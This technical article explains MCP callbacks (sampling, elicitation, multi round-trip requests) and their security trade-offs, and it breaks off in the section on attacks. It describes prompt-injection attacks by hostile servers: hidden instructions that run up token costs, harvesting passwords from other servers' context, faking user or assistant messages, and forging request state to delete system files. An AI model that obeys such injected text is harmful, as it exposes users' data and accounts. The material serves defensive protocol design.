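# Security and trust when third-party tools can call a user's AI model

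## What it means for a tool to call the user's model

A language model takes in text and produces text, so by itself it cannot open a file, search a database or send an email. An AI agent is a model joined to software that can do these things. The software gives the model a list of tools, and the model responds with a request to use one, known as a tool call. The software then runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which continues from there. Third parties write many of the tools, and some of the protocols that connect tools to agents also carry requests from tools to agents. The program behind a tool can use these requests, known as callbacks, to run the user's model, ask the user a question or start the agent.

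The main case is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Its main software development kits had nearly half a billion monthly downloads by July 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement.

MCP divides the work among three components. The host is the application the user works in, such as a chat program or a code editor, and it holds the conversation, the access to the model and the user's permissions. A server is a program, often from a third party, that offers tools or data and runs either on the user's machine or on the internet. The client is the part of the host that speaks the protocol to one server. According to the Model Context Protocol introduction, the code editor Visual Studio Code creates one client when it connects to the server of Sentry, an error-tracking service, and another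 when it connects to the next server. This separation is meant for security. Under the Model Context Protocol architecture, in the revision of 28 July 2026, the full conversation history stays with the host, and a server should not be able to read all of it or see into other servers.

### An ordinary tool call

For example, a developer might connect a code editor to a server with one tool, which summarises source code. The developer types "summarise this file", and the host sends that message to the model with descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with a request to call the summariser on the open file. The host may pause to get the developer's permission before the client passes the call to the server. The server reads the file, runs its own summarising algorithm and sends back a paragraph. The host adds the paragraph to the conversation, and the model uses it to write the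 answer that the developer reads.

The model has run twice, and both times the host assembled the prompt. The tools chapter of the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification calls tools "model-controlled" because the model can pick them without the user naming them. It advises that a human should always be able to deny a call.

Even this arrangement gives a malicious server some power. A model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, so it may follow text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from its user, which is called prompt injection. A comment in the source file or a sentence that the server's operator adds to the summary could cause it. But the server's text reaches the model only as tool descriptions and tool results, inside a prompt that the host assembles.

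### The same call with a request back to the model

Now suppose the server has no summarising algorithm. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes this version: the server reads the file and then asks the user's model to "please summarize this document in three key points". What a model produces in answer to one prompt, whether text or requests for further tools, is a completion. MCP's feature for requesting one is sampling. The steps run roughly like this:

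1. The client calls the summariser, exactly as before. This is the originating call.
2. The server reads the file, builds a prompt around its contents and asks the client for a completion.
3. The host shows the prompt to the developer, who can approve, edit or refuse it.
4. The host picks a model and runs the prompt.
5. The host shows the completion to the developer, and the client passes it to the server.
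6. The server returns the summary as the result of its tool, and the developer's conversation resumes.

The two reviews by the developer are only recommended. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026) advises hosts to keep a human in the loop but lets them design the interaction. The exchange has also changed. In Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2024), the server initiated the request itself. Since July 2026, the server has instead replied that it needs input, and the client repeats its original call with the completion attached.

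The model now runs three times, and the server supplies the prompt for the second run. In the specification's example, the server's text has the role "user", the same label that a chat program gives to what a person types. The developer asked for a summary and got one, and may see little difference on the screen.

Code editors had something similar years earlier. The Language Server Protocol, which the team behind Visual Studio Code (2016) promoted as a common standard in June 2016, connects an editor to a program that understands a particular programming language. The editor sends most of the requests. In Microsoft's overview, when a user clicks "Go to Definition", the editor sends a request and the language server responds with a location. Under Microsoft's *Base Protocol Specification*, however, a server can also have the editor display a message with a choice of actions and wait for the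 user's pick, and the protocol listing at Docs.rs includes a request from the server that changes files on the editor's side. The first Model Context Protocol (2024) specification cites this protocol as an inspiration. But a language server that displays a message gets back one of the actions it offered, whereas a server that uses sampling gets back open-ended text that somebody has to pay for, from a model that is vulnerable to prompt injection.

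### Why developers wanted it

Model providers identify their paying customers by an API key, a secret string sent with each request. O'Reilly's *MCP Sampling When Your Tools Need to Think*, an article first published by the company Block, describes three options for a server author who needs a summary or a translation. The author can write conventional code, which works poorly for tasks that need flexibility. The author can have the server call a model directly, but must then manage keys, track costs and tie every user to the same choice of model. Or the server can use the model that the user has already connected. In conference slides from 2026, the software engineer Kevin Rohan Vaz calls the problem with direct calls "API key sprawl", in which every server needs its own credentials, billing and rate limits.

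With sampling, the key stays in the host. *Sampling*, from the documentation for the Model Context Protocol's TypeScript development kit, includes a working summariser of about a dozen lines that contains no model or key. A server can send preferences about cost, speed and ability, or suggest a model by name, but the client, on the user's side, makes the final choice. A developer whose employer permits only one provider could therefore use the summariser without sending prompts to another provider.

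The most interesting security argument for sampling is that the host can inspect the prompt. When a server calls its own model, users cannot see, edit or reject what goes to the model, which Vaz counts as a fault of that design. With sampling, the prompt passes through software that the user has at least chosen. This benefit is real but limited, because the host can inspect only what the server sends by this route. The summariser has already read the file, so if it has its own network connection, a dishonest operator could copy the contents elsewhere without requesting a completion.

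The O'Reilly article also gives a good example of how heavily a server can use the user's model. Council of Mine stages a debate among nine invented characters, each with its own standing instructions. Each debate requests nineteen completions through the user's existing connection: nine for opinions, nine for votes and one for the closing synthesis. This is convenient for the server's author, but the user's account is charged for all nineteen. MCP's maintainers deprecated sampling in the revision of 28 July 2026 and now advise server authors to call a provider directly, though the feature will keep working for at least twelve months.

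### Questions, events and delegation

Besides completions, a server can request input from the user. MCP's elicitation feature lets a server ask the user a question through the host, which doesn't require running the model. The Model Context Protocol client guide gives the example of a travel server that asks the user to confirm a $3,000 trip to Barcelona before booking it. The summariser might ask which of two files with the same name the developer meant. The server gets the user's attention and whatever the user types in reply, inside an application the user trusts.

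In the remaining kind of callback, an event starts the agent. This requires an event subscription, an ongoing arrangement in which a server notifies a host of changes. *MCP Events* (Peter Alexander, 2026), a design sketch for such a feature, gives a new email, a chat message, an operations alert and a scheduled reminder as examples of events. The charter of the Model Context Protocol working group on tasks and events now lists an Events extension among its specifications. With a subscription, the summariser could notify the host each time a colleague changed the file, and the agent could write a new summary with no user present.

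*Require Server requests to be associated with Client requests*, an accepted change to the Model Context Protocol standard, ties every request for a completion or an answer to an originating call, so some action on the host's side always comes first. An event needs only a subscription, which the user may have approved weeks before.

Delegation to another agent is related to these three. The host's agent hands over a whole task, and the receiving agent works on it with its own model and tools. The request goes outward from the host, as usual, so delegation is not a callback. But it raises much the same difficulty, because an outside program is again doing model-driven work on the authority of an earlier user request.

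### Who controls, sees and pays

Four parties take part in the summariser's work: the user, the company or project that makes the host, the operator of the server, and the provider of the model. In the simple case where the user pays for the model by the amount of text, the reversal changes their positions like this:

| Party | Ordinary tool call | Server requests a completion |
|---|---|---|
| User | Writes the request and can refuse the tool call. Sees the answer. Pays for the model's work on the conversation. | Can review the server's prompt and the completion, if the host offers this. Pays for the server's use of the model as well. |
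| Host maker | Decides how the host builds prompts, which models it can use and what needs approval. The host sees the whole conversation. The maker pays to build and maintain it. | Keeps those decisions and costs, but the host now runs a prompt from outside. The host sees that prompt and the completion. |
| Server operator | Controls the tool's result. Sees the data that the call supplies. Pays for the server, including any model behind it. | Also writes a prompt and sees the completion. Pays for the server but not for the model. |
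| Model provider | Controls the model and its terms of use. Sees the prompts that the host sends. Pays for the computing and charges the account. | Keeps the same control and costs. Sees the server's text as part of the same account's traffic and charges for it. |

Other payment plans shift the cost to different parties. Under a flat subscription, the host maker or the provider may cover the extra work until the user reaches a usage limit, and in a company the employer probably pays. The server operator doesn't pay for the model in any of these cases, so it can request more text at no cost to itself.

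Under the sampling specification, the client forwards the approved request to the model but does not have to tell the provider which server wrote it. If the server's prompt breaks the provider's terms of use, the breach may well appear under the account of a developer who asked only for a file summary.

Three questions follow from these changes: what an attacker gains, what the user agreed to, and who answers for the result.

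There is already some experimental evidence of what an attacker can gain. Unit 42 built a malicious summariser and connected it to a code editor. The experiment assumed that the host, client and model all worked correctly and that only the server was hostile, either from installation or after a later compromise. The server added a hidden instruction to its prompt, which made the model write a fictional story after the summary. The story added about 1,000 words at the user's expense, but the editor's chat window displayed only the summary. This was partly because the editor condensed the tool's output before displaying it, and another host might have shown the story in full.

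It is less clear what the user has agreed to. The developer approved a summary, and it is mostly up to the host whether that approval also covers a prompt the developer never read or a second completion. The Model Context Protocol's 2024 overview states that users must explicitly approve any sampling request and should control the actual prompt, but it also states that the protocol cannot enforce this.

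Suppose the summary omits a security flaw and the developer ships the code. Several parties could be responsible. The server operator wrote the prompt, the host ran it, the provider's model composed the text, and the developer may have clicked "approve". In an ordinary tool call that runs a conventional algorithm, the server operator alone would have produced the faulty summary.

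## How a server requests a completion

The summariser can request a completion only if the client supports sampling, which is optional. Under the sampling chapter of the Model Context Protocol's 28 July 2026 revision, the client declares this support in the metadata of every request, including the call to the summariser. It can also declare support for tools during sampling and for adding context from connected servers. In the November 2025 revision, the client made these declarations once, when the connection opened. Under the current schema, a server must not infer support from an earlier request, so a host could offer sampling for one tool call and withhold it for the next. If the summariser cannot work without a completion and the client has not declared support, the server returns an error that names the missing capability.

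### The fields of the request

If the client has declared support, the server reads the developer's file and fills in the request. Only the messages and the token limit are mandatory. (Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that models read and write.) The server sets every field, but the client has more freedom over some fields than others. The values in the middle column are invented for the summariser.

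| Field | What the summariser might send | What the client may do |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | An instruction and the text of the file | Let the user edit them, which is recommended |
| System prompt | "You summarise source code for developers." | Change or ignore it without notifying the server |
| Model preferences | High priority for speed, low for intelligence | Ignore them and choose any model |
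| Token limit | 300 | Generate fewer tokens, but never more |
| Temperature (how random the output is), stop sequences, provider metadata | A low temperature | Change or ignore them |
| Context inclusion | "none" | Change or ignore it without notifying the server |
| Tools and tool choice | Nothing | Return an error if it has not declared support for tools |

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation. The client can change it without telling the server, so a host can remove an instruction that looks suspicious. But this also means an honest server can't know whether the model received its instructions. If the summariser's system prompt asks for a fixed format, the server still has to check the format of the response.

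Model preferences consist of three numbers between 0 and 1, for cost, speed and intelligence, plus optional hints. A hint is part of a model's name, so "sonnet" matches any version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. A client without access to Claude may substitute a similar model from Google. Clients should respect hints and must try them in order if there are several, but they may also ignore the preferences altogether.

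The token limit is stricter, and its stated purpose is to prevent runaway completions. But the server chooses the number, so the limit protects the user much better from a model that generates too much text than from a server that requests too much. *Secret MCP* (Jo, 2026) describes an open-source server that turns screenshots of websites into design specifications and sets a limit of at least 131,072 tokens for each design it analyses. Jo intends this as a worst-case upper bound and doesn't expect typical use to come near it, but a hostile server could send the same number. The host can protect against this by applying a lower cap, because it is allowed to generate fewer tokens than the server requested.

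### Review, the model run and the answer

Ideally, the review before the model runs would show the developer the instruction, the file's text and the system prompt, though people may not read such prompts carefully.

The result contains the completion, its role, the name of the model and, if known, the reason the model stopped. The model may have finished, reached the token limit, produced one of the stop sequences or requested a tool. A summary that stopped at the 300-token limit is probably incomplete, so Jo's server treats it as a failure and does not save it. The model's name also gives the server a little information about the user's setup, even though the server had no final say in which model was used.

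After the developer approves the completion and the client returns it, the server's code can pass the summary on unchanged, rewrite it or store it.

The developer can also refuse. Under the November 2025 revision, the client was expected to send an error with the message "User rejected sampling request". Since July 2026, the server no longer waits for a reply, so the client doesn't need to send one, and the summariser may never be notified of the refusal.

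### Server text in the user's role

Messages in a sampling request can have only two roles, "user" and "assistant", with no separate role for a server. The assistant role is for what the model wrote, and the user role covers everything else, including the summariser's instruction and the file.

Some developers build their models to give different weight to different sources. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" in which each instruction has a level of authority. The Model Spec itself (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, has them obey users and developers except in certain categories that call for refusal or a safer answer. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, gives the order of authority as platform, developer, user and guideline, with untrusted data ignored by default.

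In an ordinary tool call, the summariser's text reaches the model as a tool result, which the model should treat as untrusted data. In a sampling request, the same text can arrive labelled as a message from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey, even though the server is no more trustworthy. A system prompt from the server could carry even more authority than a user message if the host forwards it unchanged. The server can also write messages in the assistant role, so it could invent an earlier reply in which the model agreed to something.

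Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, call this sampling without origin authentication. They examined three hosts, Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue, and found that none of them visually distinguishes a server's message from a user's. This is weak evidence about actual hosts, because the paper's example has the server declare the sampling capability, when in MCP the client declares it, and because a missing label means little unless the host runs sampling requests.

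Maloyan and Namiot make a better argument about the specification, which lets servers write in the user role without requiring hosts to mark which messages came from a server. One could object that the fault lies with the hosts. They do always know where a request came from, since each client talks to a single server, but no rule obliges them to show it.

The harm a false user message can do also depends on what else is in the prompt. A sampling request is a separate model run, so by default the summariser's text stays out of the developer's conversation. If the run contains only the server's own text, there is less to steal or misuse.

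A more accurate label might not help the model much. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) measured how strongly a model's internal state represents each piece of text as coming from the user, from the model's own reasoning or from its earlier answers. Text in the style of reasoning still registered as reasoning when the whole conversation was inside user tags. In a simulated injection, only the text in a user's style registered strongly as the user's, at 82% on average. If this holds generally, a server could imitate a trusted source by style alone, and an origin label would be more useful to the host's software and the person reviewing the request than to the model.

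### Context from other servers

The includeContext field determines whether the host should add context to the server's prompt. Model Context Protocol's *Enum ContextInclusion*, from a development kit's documentation, lists three values. With "none", the default, the host adds nothing. With "thisServer" it adds context from the server that sent the request, and with "allServers" it adds context from every server connected to the host.

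Suppose the developer has also connected an email server. The summariser sets the field to "allServers" and adds a line to its prompt requesting any passwords in the available context. If the host complies, material from the email server enters the prompt, the model copies a password into the completion, and the client delivers it to the summariser, even though the two servers never communicate. This would defeat the rule that a server should not see into other servers, which is why the client may ignore the field. The specification gives the example of a client that limits its response to avoid sharing sensitive information.

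An honest server can't rely on the field either. Jo's system analyses several websites in turn and sets the field to "none" in each request to keep details from one site out of the description of another. Jo notes that this is only a request to the client, not a security boundary, and recommends a fresh process or a direct call to a provider where isolation matters. In Jo's test, neither of two requests contained identifiers from the other's site. The test used a scripted stand-in for the model, so it checks how the server builds its requests but doesn't show how a real host handles them.

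The first specification, from November 2024, presented context from servers as an optional part of sampling. In *Sampling With Tools* (SEP-1577), a proposal from September 2025, Chafik (2025) argued that the field for requesting this context was ambiguous and that this may have contributed to low adoption of sampling. The November 2025 revision discouraged the field's values "thisServer" and "allServers" and introduced a separate declaration for clients that support them. In Chafik's text, a rule that would have required an error when a server used these values without that declaration is crossed out, leaving only a recommendation that servers not do so.

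At that point the two values were only "soft-deprecated", with no removal date. A later proposal, described by the Model Context Protocol project, introduced formal life-cycle states for features and a minimum period before removal. The July 2026 revision lists both values as deprecated, and the maintainers will remove them no later than they remove sampling itself.

### Tools inside a sampling request

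Chafik's main proposal was to let the model use tools during sampling. Previously, a server that wanted this had to describe its tools in the prompt and extract the model's choices from ordinary text. Since November 2025, a server has been able to attach tool definitions to its request, each with a name, a description and the inputs the tool accepts. These definitions are valid only for that request and need not match any tool the server has registered with the host, so a developer who checked the summariser's listed tools at installation may never have seen them.

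The model requests a tool and the server executes it. The specification illustrates this with a question about the weather in two cities:

1. The client calls a tool on the server. The server replies that it needs a completion and supplies the question "What's the weather like in Paris and London?", a tool named get_weather and a limit of 1,000 tokens.
2. The user approves the request, and the client sends it to the model.
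3. The model requests get_weather twice, once for each city. Each request has its own identifier.
4. The user approves the two tool requests, and the client returns them to the server by repeating its call.
5. The server runs the tool and gets 18°C and partly cloudy for Paris, and 15°C and rain for London.
6. The server asks for another completion. It sends the original question, the model's two requests and the two results, along with the tool definition.
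7. The user approves again, and the model writes a short comparison of the two cities.
8. The user approves the answer, and the client repeats its call once more to deliver it.

One question has led to two model runs, three calls from the client and four approvals, if the host implements every recommended review. The server resends the history because messages should not persist from one sampling request to the next. The server therefore also supplies the record of what the model did earlier. The chapter recommends that both sides validate message content, but it has no specific rule requiring the client to compare this record with the model's actual output.

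Tool results also return in the user role, but their type identifies them as results, and a message that contains them must contain nothing else. This lets a client translate them into the separate tool role that some providers use. An ordinary text message from the server has no such label.

The server can continue the loop while it needs more results. It can set the tool choice to "auto", which leaves the decision to the model, "required", which forces at least one tool request, or "none", which forbids tool requests and can force a final answer. Some servers use "required" without running a tool. Chafik describes this as a common workaround for getting data in a fixed format, since the model has to fill in the tool's inputs.

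Because the server runs these tools, the feature doesn't by itself give the summariser access to the developer's email or other connected services. A host could add such access. Chafik considered letting users select tools from other servers during approval, which would need no change to the protocol. But Chafik warned that a user who approved a Gmail tool by mistake would give the requesting server access to private emails through sampling.

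### Mandatory and recommended rules

The specification distinguishes "must", which is binding, from "should", which an implementer can depart from for a good reason. Most of the binding rules on sampling govern how the client and server exchange messages. The client must declare its support for sampling, and the server must not send tools to a client that hasn't declared support for them. If a server does so anyway, the client must return an error. Every tool request needs a result with the same identifier before the conversation continues.

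Two binding rules protect the user more directly. The client must respect the token limit, and both sides must handle sensitive data "appropriately", a word the chapter doesn't define.

The two reviews by the user are only recommendations, as they were in the Model Context Protocol sampling chapter of November 2024. Limits on how often a server can make requests and on the number of rounds in a tool loop are also only recommended. This may be because the protocol governs messages between programs and can't detect whether a person looked at a screen, and because some hosts run with no person present. But a host could run unlimited requests from the summariser without showing any to the user and still satisfy nearly every binding rule in the chapter.

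## Replacing open callbacks with repeated calls

The way a server's request reaches the host determines when the server can send it and how much the host knows about its purpose. Under the November 2025 revision of MCP, a server could send a request whenever it had an open connection to the client. A proposal from February 2026 tied every such request to the call that prompted it. The revision of 28 July 2026 replaced these requests with repeated calls.

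### Requests over an open stream

An ordinary web exchange is one request and one response. To send anything more, a remote MCP server used a stream, a response that stays open so the server can keep adding messages. The client answered these messages in separate requests.

When the client called the summariser, the server could respond with a stream and put a sampling request on it before the final summary. The client could also open a stream that belonged to no call. Model Context Protocol's *Require Server requests to be associated with a Client request* (2026) quotes the November 2025 revision on both kinds of stream. Requests on a call's response stream "should" relate to that call, and messages on a stream that belonged to no call "should" be unrelated to any call in progress.

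This wording did not stop a server from requesting a completion unprompted. The proposal includes an example of a background task that requests one every 60 seconds. With a task like that, the summariser could have run the developer's model all night, as long as the host kept the stream open and answered the requests.

### Tying each request to an originating call

The proposal is SEP-2260 in the numbering that MCP's maintainers use for changes to the standard. The working group on transports, the part of MCP that covers how messages travel, wrote it in February 2026. It lets a server request a model completion or ask the user a question only while the server is processing a client's request, such as a tool call. A client that receives a standalone request should return an error.

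One reason for the change was that the software that carries messages would no longer need a permanent channel from server to client. The working group also argued that users would understand why a question had appeared, and that a client can make a better decision about a request when the request's purpose is clear. Finally, the change would break very little. A scan of GitHub, the largest public host of source code, found only one project that made standalone requests, and it was a contrived scenario by the proposal's own author.

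The proposal does not explain how the scan worked, and a scan of GitHub would miss private code. But the finding is easy to believe, because the standalone stream was optional, so server authors could not count on a client opening one.

I'd put less weight on the argument about users' understanding.

The model chooses many tool calls itself, so the user may never have noticed the call that led to a request. A hostile summariser can also make its request during the next call, and an agent working through a large codebase might make dozens of calls in an hour. The rule restricts when a server can make a request and lets the host see which call led to it, but it doesn't restrict what the request contains.

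### The load-balancer problem

SEP-2260 still let the server hold a stream open during a call, which caused trouble for large services. These run many identical copies of a server, called instances, and a load balancer assigns each incoming request to one of them. Roth, McCaffrey and Zimmerman (2026), in *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, describe what can happen when a tool needs an answer from the user:

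1. The client calls the tool, and the load balancer picks instance A.
2. Instance A sends a question over the stream and keeps the half-finished call in memory.
3. The client sends the answer as a new request, and the load balancer picks instance B.
4. Instance B has an answer to a question it never asked, while instance A is still waiting.

One workaround is a database that all the instances share. This is expensive for something as simple as a weather tool, and the tool stops working if the database fails. The other is to route each client to the same instance every time, which spreads the load unevenly and loses the call if that instance goes down. Both also tie up a connection and an instance until the user replies, which could take days or never happen.

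Roth and colleagues report that these difficulties kept adoption of sampling and elicitation very low, or blocked it, for many remote servers. In the Model Context Protocol's release announcement, the head of product at the database company Supabase says the company wanted its tools to confirm costs and deletions with users, but this was hard because its server kept no state between requests.

SEP-2322 replaces open callbacks with multi round-trip requests. The server ends the call by replying "input required", and the client repeats the call with the answers attached. Because the second call contains everything the server needs, any instance of the server can process it. The main motives were therefore cost and reliability, and the security benefits were largely a side effect.

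Since July 2026, servers must use this pattern for every completion and every question to the user. They can use it only when a client calls a tool, reads a resource (data that the server offers) or fetches a prompt template, so they can't request a completion when a host retrieves their list of tools.

### One exchange, message by message

For the summariser, the exchange has four messages. The names and values here are invented, but the structure follows the specification.

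| Message | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Client calls the tool | Request ID 1, the tool's name and the file's name |
| Server replies | ID 1, the result type "input_required", a sampling request under the key "summary", and a request state |
| Client calls the tool again | ID 2, the same tool and file, the completion under the key "summary", and the same request state |
| Server replies | ID 2, the result type "complete", and the finished summary |

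Between the second and third messages, the host can show the prompt to the developer and run the model. The two calls need different IDs because they are independent requests. The keys let a server request several things in one reply, such as a completion and a confirmation, and match each answer to its request.

The request state is an opaque string that the client returns unchanged. The summariser could work without one, but a server that asks questions in sequence usually needs one. Roth and colleagues illustrate this with a tool for Azure DevOps, Microsoft's project-tracking service. The client asks the tool to mark bug 4522 as resolved, and the server asks how it was resolved. The user chooses "Duplicate", and the client repeats the call with that answer. The tracker requires duplicates to link to the original bug, so the server asks for the original's number.

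The third call contains the new answer, 4301, but not the earlier one. The server stores nothing between calls, so it put "Duplicate" in the request state when it asked the second question. It now reads the state, combines the two answers and marks bug 4522 as a duplicate of 4301.

### Why a server can't trust its own request state

The client must not inspect or change the request state, but a malicious client can ignore that rule to attack the server. Someone who has copied a client's messages could also attack it. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), a chapter of the July 2026 revision, therefore requires servers to treat returned state as attacker-controlled.

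The state in the bug-tracker example begins with a string that decodes to {"resolution":"Duplicate"}. The base64 encoding uses no secret, so anyone could decode the string, change the resolution and encode it again. Körbächer (2026) gives a more dangerous example in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*. A server is about to delete files a, b and c, and the state records that it is at step 1. The client returns a state that records step 2 and names /etc/passwd, a system file that lists user accounts. The server treats the deletion as already confirmed by the user and deletes /etc/passwd instead.

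Skipping the confirmation is probably the smaller problem, because a client that forges state could just as easily invent the user's "yes". Changing the target is worse if the server checked permissions only at step 1.

### A sealed state and its limits

A server can protect the state by sealing it with a code that only the server can compute. *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents* (Caldeira, 2026) demonstrates this with an agent that asks to run a script that deletes old user records from a production database. The server seals its state for five minutes while a person decides. The following version adds the user's identity, which Caldeira recommends but the demonstration leaves out.

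Suppose that Dana's agent makes the call at 14:00. The server writes a short message, *m*, with four entries:

- the user, Dana
- a digest of the call, which is a short fingerprint computed from the tool's name, the database and the script
- an expiry time of 14:05
- the current step, "awaiting confirmation"

The server then computes an integrity code from *m* and a secret key *K*, using a standard method called HMAC. The request state consists of both parts:

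state = *m* + HMAC(*K*, *m*)

When the state comes back, the server recomputes the code and compares the entries with the new call. Without *K*, an attacker has no practical way to compute the right code for a different message. Each check blocks a different attack:

| What the attacker does | Check that fails |
|---|---|
| Changes the step to "confirmed" | Integrity code |
| Copies Dana's state and uses it from another account | User's identity |
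| Returns the state at 14:20 | Expiry |
| Attaches the state to a call that names a different script | Digest of the call |
| Sends Dana's complete, confirmed call again at 14:02 | None |

The last attack works because the server checks only the state, the caller, the arguments and the time, not whether it has accepted the same state before. If the first call ran the script at 14:01, an identical call at 14:02 runs it again.

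The July 2026 revision warns about this and requires servers to enforce single use where it matters. Körbächer suggests adding a unique identifier to the state and having the server record it at first use. All server instances must share that record and check and update it in one indivisible step, or two copies that arrive together could both pass. This brings back some of the shared storage that the new pattern was supposed to avoid, though only for operations that need it.

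The integrity code is mandatory if the state affects permissions, access to resources or the server's business logic. The other three checks are recommendations. SEP-2322, by contrast, had only recommended encrypting the state where tampering was a concern, but had required servers to tie the state to the user whenever it contained data specific to that user.

Development kits differ in how much protection they set up for the server's author. According to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, the main server class in the Python kit encrypts and seals the state by default, with a limit of ten minutes per round. It also ties each recorded answer to the exact question the user saw. But if the server doesn't authenticate its users, the identity check has no effect unless the author supplies an identity from elsewhere. Model Context Protocol's *input_required*, from the TypeScript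 kit's documentation, tells authors to turn on protection themselves. That kit's seal leaves the contents readable, so the state shouldn't contain secrets.

Sealing also can't correct a false entry. If a server writes "confirmed" into the state before the user has answered, anyone who returns that state gets past the confirmation with a valid code.

### When a repeated call repeats its effects

A server might also repeat an action when no attacker is involved. Under the old pattern, the server's code paused in the middle of a call and continued when the answer arrived, but under the new one it starts from the beginning each time the client repeats the call. If the migration server opened a support ticket before asking Dana to confirm, the same code would open one ticket under the old pattern and two under the new one.

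Lost replies cause the same problem. Earlier revisions let a client reconnect to a broken stream and collect the messages it had missed. According to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes for July 2026, the new revision removes this feature and has the client send the call again under a new ID. If the connection failed just after the script finished, the second call would run the script again. tianpan.co's *The Idempotency Key Your Agent Never Sent* (2026) explains that agents often treat a timeout as a failure and try again, even though the outcome is unknown. Trying again is harmless when the call only reads a record, but it can duplicate an order or a refund.

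An operation is idempotent if performing it several times has the same effect as performing it once. Setting a bug's status to "resolved" is idempotent, while sending an email is not. In slides for an MCP developer conference, Munjal stresses that the effect has to stay the same, which is harder than returning "ok" twice. Emails, audit records and usage meters all count as effects.

The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique value that the caller attaches to an operation and reuses whenever it repeats the request. TinyFish's *retries were built for a deterministic world* describes a payment that succeeds but whose acknowledgement gets lost. When the client retries with the same key, the server returns the stored result instead of charging the customer again.

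MCP's request ID can't serve as this key because it has to change with every call. The server could put an identifier for the operation in the sealed state, which would link the second and later calls. But the first call has no state, so if the server's first reply is lost, the client starts again and the server treats the retry as a new operation. To cover that case, the client has to create the key, perhaps sending it as an ordinary tool argument. The host's software should probably create the key rather than the model, because the model might choose a new one when it retries.

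The US National Security Agency says in its May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, that idempotency is "not directly enforced by MCP" and that responsibility falls to the client's side, where developers may implement it badly or overlook it. It recommends that messages include expiry times and protection against replay, and that signatures tie each request to its time and context.

The guidance cites the November 2025 revision. The July 2026 rules for request state match part of this advice, but they don't cover calls that have no state. Making the client responsible is also not enough, because the server has to recognise the client's key and refuse to run the operation again.

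### Re-entrancy and the DAO theft

A related error, re-entrancy, occurs when something calls a program again before it has finished an earlier call. The best-known case is the theft from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. In June 2016 an attacker took about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth roughly $50 million. In simplified form, the fund processed a withdrawal like this:

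1. Check the investor's balance.
2. Send the money.
3. Set the balance to zero.

The attacker's account was itself a program that requested another withdrawal whenever it received money. The fund had not yet reached step 3, so each time it found the original balance and paid again. The fix is to swap the last two steps. If the fund sets the balance to zero before sending the money, the second request finds nothing to withdraw. More generally, a program should update its own records before it calls outside code.

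In MCP, a server calls outside code when it requests a completion or an answer. With the old streams, the server's code paused while the host worked, and the client could call the same tool again during the pause. The new pattern leaves no paused code because the first call has ended, but the whole operation is still unfinished.

A server that redeems gift vouchers might check that a voucher is unused and ask the user to confirm, then pay out and mark the voucher as used after the second call. If a client starts two redemptions of the same voucher before answering either question, both pass the check and can lead to a payment. Sealing doesn't prevent this, because both request states are genuine.

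The server could apply the lesson of The DAO by marking the voucher as reserved before asking. This is harder than on Ethereum, where a failed transaction undoes its changes. An MCP server must not assume that the client will ever call again, so the reservation needs an expiry. The server's code also starts from the top on the second call, so it has to recognise its own reservation, for example from an identifier in the sealed state. For a simple voucher, it may be easier to check and mark it in one indivisible step just before paying.

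### What the new pattern leaves open

The new pattern gives the user some protection. A server can no longer start an exchange to request a completion or an answer, although event subscriptions raise their own problems. According to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, a client built with the TypeScript kit drops any request a server sends over a connection that uses the new revision. The host can also decline by not repeating the call.

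The content of the requests has barely changed. The server still writes the prompt, and the sampling request has the same fields in a reply as it had on a stream. The NSA described MCP as reversing the usual pattern of clients requesting things from servers. That description still fits the summariser, even though the client now starts every exchange.

The host's developer may not see the reversal. In the Python, TypeScript and Ruby kits, the developer registers a function that answers each kind of request. The kit then calls that function and repeats the tool call automatically, for up to ten rounds by default. Model Context Protocol's Python documentation describes the intermediate rounds as "invisible to the caller".

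The registered function can display the prompt and wait for the user's approval, but it can also answer without asking anyone. In the Python documentation's example, the server asks which region a database should be in, and the function accepts the question and returns a fixed region. That is reasonable in a demonstration, but a host that did the same would be answering for a user who never saw the question. Model Context Protocol's *Handle requests from the server* explains how developers using the TypeScript kit can turn off automatic answering and process each round in their own code.

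The old pattern is also still in use. The TypeScript kit's current version defaults to the older protocol, and developers must opt in to the new one. When a server built with that kit replies "input required" to an older client, the kit converts the reply into server-initiated requests. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests (MRTR)*, a pre-release page for the C# kit, allows the old requests over local connections even under the new revision. A host maker who relies on the new rule therefore has to check which revision each connection uses and how the kit implements it.

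## Attacks through requested completions

The July 2026 revision changed how a server's request reaches the host, but a hostile server can still put any text in the prompt. The harm this can do depends mostly on the host, which controls what else goes into the prompt, where the completion goes and which tools the model can use.

The clearest examples are three attacks that Unit 42 demonstrated on a coding assistant, including the hidden story described earlier. Each attack began with an ordinary request to summarise a source file. The researchers built their malicious summariser from "everything", a sample server from Anthropic that exercises all of MCP's features. They didn't name the assistant, because other products that support sampling could have the same weaknesses. They published one successful example of each attack and no success rates, so their work shows that the attacks can succeed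 on one host, but not how often they do.

### The server's text enters the model

In ordinary prompt injection, the attacker's text competes with the user's request and the host's instructions in a single prompt. An attack is easier for a server that uses sampling, because the server writes the prompt and, unless the host adds something, the model receives only the server's text. The user's task isn't in that prompt, so the server doesn't need to trick the model into abandoning it.

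The direct harm is misuse of the user's account. The summariser's operator could have the model draft scam emails and collect the results. The model might refuse, but the attack needs no private data or tools. It only needs the host to run the request, which can happen if the developer approves it without reading it closely or if the host never displays it.

A host is exposed only if its maker has built in support for sampling. *MCP Clients*, a third-party survey published by modelcontextprotocol.info in October 2026, tested MCP's Python kit and found that it declared support for sampling only when the application supplied a function to handle it.

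### The completion returns to the server

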